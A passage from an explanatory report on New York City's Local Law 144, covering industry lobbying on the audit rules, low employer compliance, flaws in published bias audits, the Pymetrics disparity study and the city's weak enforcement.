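| Publish a general statement instead of ratios | US Chamber | No |
| Let customers rely on a vendor's audit | HireVue, US Chamber | Partly, usually if they contribute data |
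| Stop exempting models built without cross-validation | HireVue | Yes |
| Delay enforcement | ADP, HireVue, US Chamber, O'Sullivan | Partly |

HireVue's request about cross-validation, which tests a model on data held back from training, would have broadened the law. The December draft counted software as machine learning only if its developers had used such a step, and HireVue warned that a vendor could escape the law by skipping it. The final definition dropped this condition.

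Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, blame industry lobbying for the narrow definition. They interviewed 16 experts and practitioners who worked with the law, and concluded that it had failed to create an effective system of audits. The public comments only partly fit their account. ADP liked the narrow definition and the US Chamber wanted a narrower one, but DCWP had written the main restrictions before either commented on the draft, so those comments cannot have been the source. Earlier private lobbying could have been, and their interviewees were well placed to know about it. Pymetrics did not publicly seek the restrictions.

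The delays are easier to link to what companies requested. The law took effect on 1 January 2023, but DCWP was still revising its rules and postponed enforcement to 15 April. In April it published the final rules and postponed enforcement again, to 5 July, as Maurer (2023) reported in *NYC AI Bias Law's Enforcement Date Postponed Again*. ADP had asked for 180 days after the final rules, HireVue for six months, and the US Chamber for at least a year from 15 April. DCWP gave employers about three months. Companies got part of what they wanted, but some delay was hard to avoid because the agency had not finished its rules by the law's starting date. O'Sullivan, who was not defending a hiring tool, had also asked for more time so that vendors could collect data on candidates' race and sex.

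## What has happened since enforcement began in 2023?

Few employers have published audits since July 2023, and the city is not known to have fined anyone under Local Law 144. Many of the published audits lack data on candidates' race or sex. When state auditors rechecked a group of companies that the city had reviewed, they found at least 17 possible violations where the city had found one. The city agency that enforces the law has had a more aggressive commissioner since January 2026, but his best-known cases concern other laws.

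### How many employers complied

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reported the first systematic count of the audits and candidate notices employers had posted. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers as job seekers would, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. Most of the employers came from a list of those that had hired Cornell graduates, so the results may not hold for warehouses or shops.

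A missing audit does not prove a violation. The employer may not use an AEDT, or may use similar software but give its score too little weight for the law to apply. It may have emailed its notices to candidates, or posted its audit where the students didn't find it. It may also be breaking the law, either because it doesn't know the law exists or because it has decided to keep a bad result private. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider cannot tell these cases apart. They could count the employers that complied, but could not determine how many were required to.

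Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used automated hiring tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for New York jobs. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that other employers were avoiding the tools too, even though the city was not enforcing the law.

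Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, the four-fifths threshold. But auditors interviewed by Groves and colleagues for the companion study said that many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market fall below it. Several said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues also knew of one employer that had taken down a report with low ratios in two demographic categories and did not reply when they asked about it.

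An employer whose audit shows bad results has a reason to hide it. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine for not complying at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. A discrimination lawsuit can cost much more, and a published impact ratio of 0.6 would help the plaintiff. The evidence that employers withhold audits comes mostly from interviews, so nobody knows how often it happens.

### What the published audits contain

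In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. After hundreds of hours of searching, they found 116 audits in 44 reports (one report can cover several tools or jobs). The reports came from 31 organizations, including about 2 percent of the Fortune 500. The researchers found 25 reports from 2023 but a 2024 follow-up for only 13 of them, although the law requires one every year.

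In this larger collection, 53 percent of the audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This conflicts less with the earlier count than it seems to, because a full audit can contain more than 20 ratios and a single low one puts it in the 53 percent. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, not by sex alone.

Three-quarters of the reports used historical data and 16 percent used test data. Gerchick and colleagues couldn't tell which kind the rest used. Some auditors had made up test scores with a random-number generator. If every applicant's score is random, about half of each group will score above the median, so the audit measures the random-number generator and not how the software treats real people.

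Employers are allowed to pool their historical data, but readers usually couldn't tell how much of it came from the employer that posted the audit. Reports on HireVue tools from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington appeared to share results from the same underlying analyses. The rules may allow this, but applicants learn little from shared results about the company they are applying to.

Auditors also calculated the ratios differently. More than half of the audits contained a ratio above 1, which should be impossible because the formula divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate. Most of these ratios occurred because auditors differed on which groups to include when identifying the highest rate.

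Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) work for Eticas, which sells software for these audits. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, they pointed out that the law doesn't limit the age of the data or specify where it must come from. The mix of groups in some audits made them doubt that the applicants were New Yorkers. They added that auditors have to rely on data supplied by the company they are auditing. Eticas proposed that regulators fully re-examine a small share of audited systems, as inspectors do in other industries.

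They also wanted to abolish the rule that lets auditors leave out groups making up less than 2 percent of the data. In the census figures they cite, people of two or more races make up about 3.4 percent of New Yorkers, but the men and women in that group each make up less than 2 percent. An audit whose applicants matched the city's population could therefore omit both from the combined results. But the rule also prevents auditors from publishing ratios based on only two or three people.

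### How much missing data can matter

Of the 116 audits, 83 percent were missing data on the race or sex of some candidates. Several were missing it for well over half of candidates.

In the earlier example, a tool advanced 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. Suppose another 50 applicants did not give their sex. The audit would leave them out and still report an impact ratio of 0.8 for women. Gerchick and colleagues tested how wrong such a figure could be by assigning all the applicants with missing demographic data to one group. If a group has *n* known applicants, of whom *s* advanced, and *x* applicants have missing data, its true selection rate lies between *s*/(*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*).

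If all 50 missing applicants were women and the tool rejected every one, the women's rate would be 40/150, or 0.27. If the tool advanced all 50, their rate would be 90/150, or 0.6. Dividing by the men's rate of 0.5 gives a ratio anywhere from 0.53 to 1.2. At the upper end, women would have the highest rate, so under the city's formula their ratio would be 1 and the men's would be 0.83.

The missing people are unlikely to all belong to one group. If 25 of the 50 were women and the men's rate stayed at 0.5, the range of possible ratios would narrow to between 0.64 and 1.04. In the audits that disclosed how many people were missing, Gerchick and colleagues found that 70 percent of the ratios could be below 0.8 under the extreme assumption, and 28 percent if the missing people had the same mix of races and sexes as everyone else. An employer cannot treat a reported ratio of 0.85 as safe if half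 the applicants are missing from the data, though neither percentage estimates how many tools are biased.

### What pooled results hid at Pymetrics

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study of Pymetrics' software, analyzed about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. The applications date from December 2018 to December 2022, before enforcement began, and do not come from Local Law 144 audits. The study therefore provides evidence about the method the city uses, but not about compliance with the law.

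When the researchers pooled all the applications, the software recommended 58.3 percent of white applicants and 52.5 percent of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. The ratios for the other racial groups were also above 0.8. These results agreed with a 2023 analysis by Pymetrics researchers, including Polli.

The researchers then looked at each position separately, which is how federal guidelines define adverse impact. They counted a position only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was too large to attribute to chance, after adjusting for the number of positions tested. By that standard, 10.6 percent of positions had an adverse impact on Black applicants. Black candidates submitted about 40,000 applications to these positions, or 26 percent of their total. For Asian applicants the figures were 5.3 percent of positions and 15 percent of applications.

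O'Sullivan had warned DCWP that combined figures could hide such gaps. Bana, one of the study's authors, gave the example of a model that favors a group for warehouse jobs and disfavors it for finance jobs when she spoke to Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*. With invented numbers, it could look like this:

| Job | Black applicants advanced | White applicants advanced | Lowest impact ratio |
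|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 80 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.75 (white) |
| Finance | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.60 (Black) |
| Both together | 110 of 200 | 110 of 200 | 1.00 |

New York's rules let an auditor publish only the bottom row. Bommasani and colleagues note that the city's worked example appears to merge data from different positions and employers, and they recommend measuring each position separately. Each ratio would then be based on fewer people. The researchers had to exclude positions where fewer than 30 applicants had given their race.

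The results are awkward for Polli, who had said that Pymetrics would not release a model that failed its bias test, but they don't prove that it released one. A model can pass on a test group and fail on actual applicants if the two groups differ. But Pymetrics said it also checked real candidates' results, which should have revealed some of these disparities. The researchers couldn't see how the company had developed its models or whether a fairer one was available. They also didn't measure whether the models picked good employees, so it is unclear whether the disparities were unlawful.

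Pymetrics supplied the data voluntarily and could not veto the findings. The researchers thank Polli, among others, for helping them understand the data. Harver, which now owns Pymetrics, did not respond when Lichtenberg (2026) requested comment for *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds 'clear racial disparities'*.

The study also found that 4 percent of the people who applied to ten positions got no recommendation for any of them, more than chance would produce. Comparing groups would not reveal this problem. One likely reason for it is that Pymetrics reused a person's game results for 330 days, so someone who did badly once took the same results to the next employer. In an earlier experiment, researchers sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies, and the rate of rejection by every company applied to was about what independent decisions would produce.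 The difference may come from one vendor screening for many employers, though the two studies covered different kinds of jobs and the experiment counted callbacks instead of test results.

### How the city enforced the law

In June 2025, Vilda Vera Mayuga, then head of DCWP, told a City Council committee that the agency was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues" (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). She said Mayor de Blasio's administration had given the agency no new resources for the law. DCWP had not received many complaints, and she promised to continue an "education-first" approach.

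The New York State Comptroller audited DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. In a December 2025 report, the comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The comptroller's staff tested 311, the city's hotline, by calling to complain about hiring tools. The hotline misrouted 75 percent of the calls, which never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the hotline told one caller to complain to the employer.

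So the small number of complaints is weak evidence of how many employers were breaking the law. Candidates also can't complain about a tool they don't know about, and they usually learn of it from the employer's notice, which an employer that ignores the law doesn't send.

DCWP had checked 32 companies' audits and found one problem. The comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and the way employers posted the results. DCWP had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which had agreed to help. It had taken the 32 companies from Cornell and American Civil Liberties Union lists of employers with published audits. Its review missed employers that had published nothing, who may include some of the worst violators.

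The comptroller's staff concluded that DCWP could investigate without a complaint but rarely did. Wright and colleagues had thought that the law gave the agency no such power.

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route and track complaints properly, consult the technology office, monitor whether employers renew their audits, and use interviews and demonstrations of the software. But it declined to research why so few people complained, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to fully investigate all the possible violations the comptroller had identified.

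Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells Local Law 144 audits and benefits if employers expect stricter enforcement. They call enforcement actions "rare", which suggests there were some, but they mention no fine. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they published in June 2025. The Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (August 2026), a summary by lawyers, says DCWP may impose daily penalties but names no employer that has paid one. The agency could have settled a case without publicity.

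### A new commissioner and a weaker federal backstop

Sam Levine became DCWP's commissioner in January 2026 under the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani. He had led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, where his work included addressing discrimination by AI. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) describes his early cases, which involved delivery workers' pay and employment agencies that charged job seekers illegal fees. DCWP won a judgment against one agency for more than $2.2 million in penalties and nearly $1 million in restitution. None of the cases the law firm describes was brought under Local Law 144.

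Levine has more resources than Mayuga had. Mamdani has increased DCWP's budget and staff, and the agency has a new research and analytics division, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). Law360's *NYC Data Chief On $131M DoorDash Wage Deal, New Division* reported that the division helped recover $131.5 million from DoorDash for delivery workers. In November, WilmerHale named algorithmic decision-making as one of the agency's areas of scrutiny and advised companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. The same staff could check employers' audits, but that would depart from the reliance on complaints that DCWP defended in 2025.

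The New York City Council has ordered more research but has not tightened the audit requirements. Its *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires the city's technology department to study how algorithms and AEDTs affect municipal employees, including in hiring. The Council passed it in December 2025, and it became law without the mayor's signature. The department must report within three months of finishing the study, but the law sets no deadline for the study itself. The law adds no duties for private employers.

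The federal government has retreated from disparate impact, the doctrine that gives a low impact ratio most of its legal force. President Trump signed an executive order against it in 2025, before the Justice Department and the EEOC took the steps described earlier. Burrows writes that the EEOC began applying existing civil rights law to hiring technology when she chaired it, and that this law remains one of the few ways to hold anyone accountable for such tools. Local Law 144 depends heavily on civil rights law because it sets no passing score of its own. If federal agencies stop pursuing these cases, employers may worry less about publishing a low ratio but also have less reason to improve it.

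Private lawsuits continue. Derek Mobley, a Black job seeker, sued the software company Workday in 2023, alleging discrimination based on race, age and disability. He had applied unsuccessfully more than 100 times to companies that used Workday's tools. According to Dunham, the judge has ruled that Workday can be treated as an employer under federal law because it does screening that its customers would otherwise do themselves. That reasoning could make vendors liable for discrimination, even though Local Law 144 fines only employers and employment agencies.

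Two states have since chosen different rules. Since January 2026, Illinois has banned employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect and required them to tell employees when they use AI, according to the Washington Legal Foundation. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, requires notice to applicants and employees but no bias audit. When deciding a discrimination claim, courts there may still consider whether the employer tested its software for bias.
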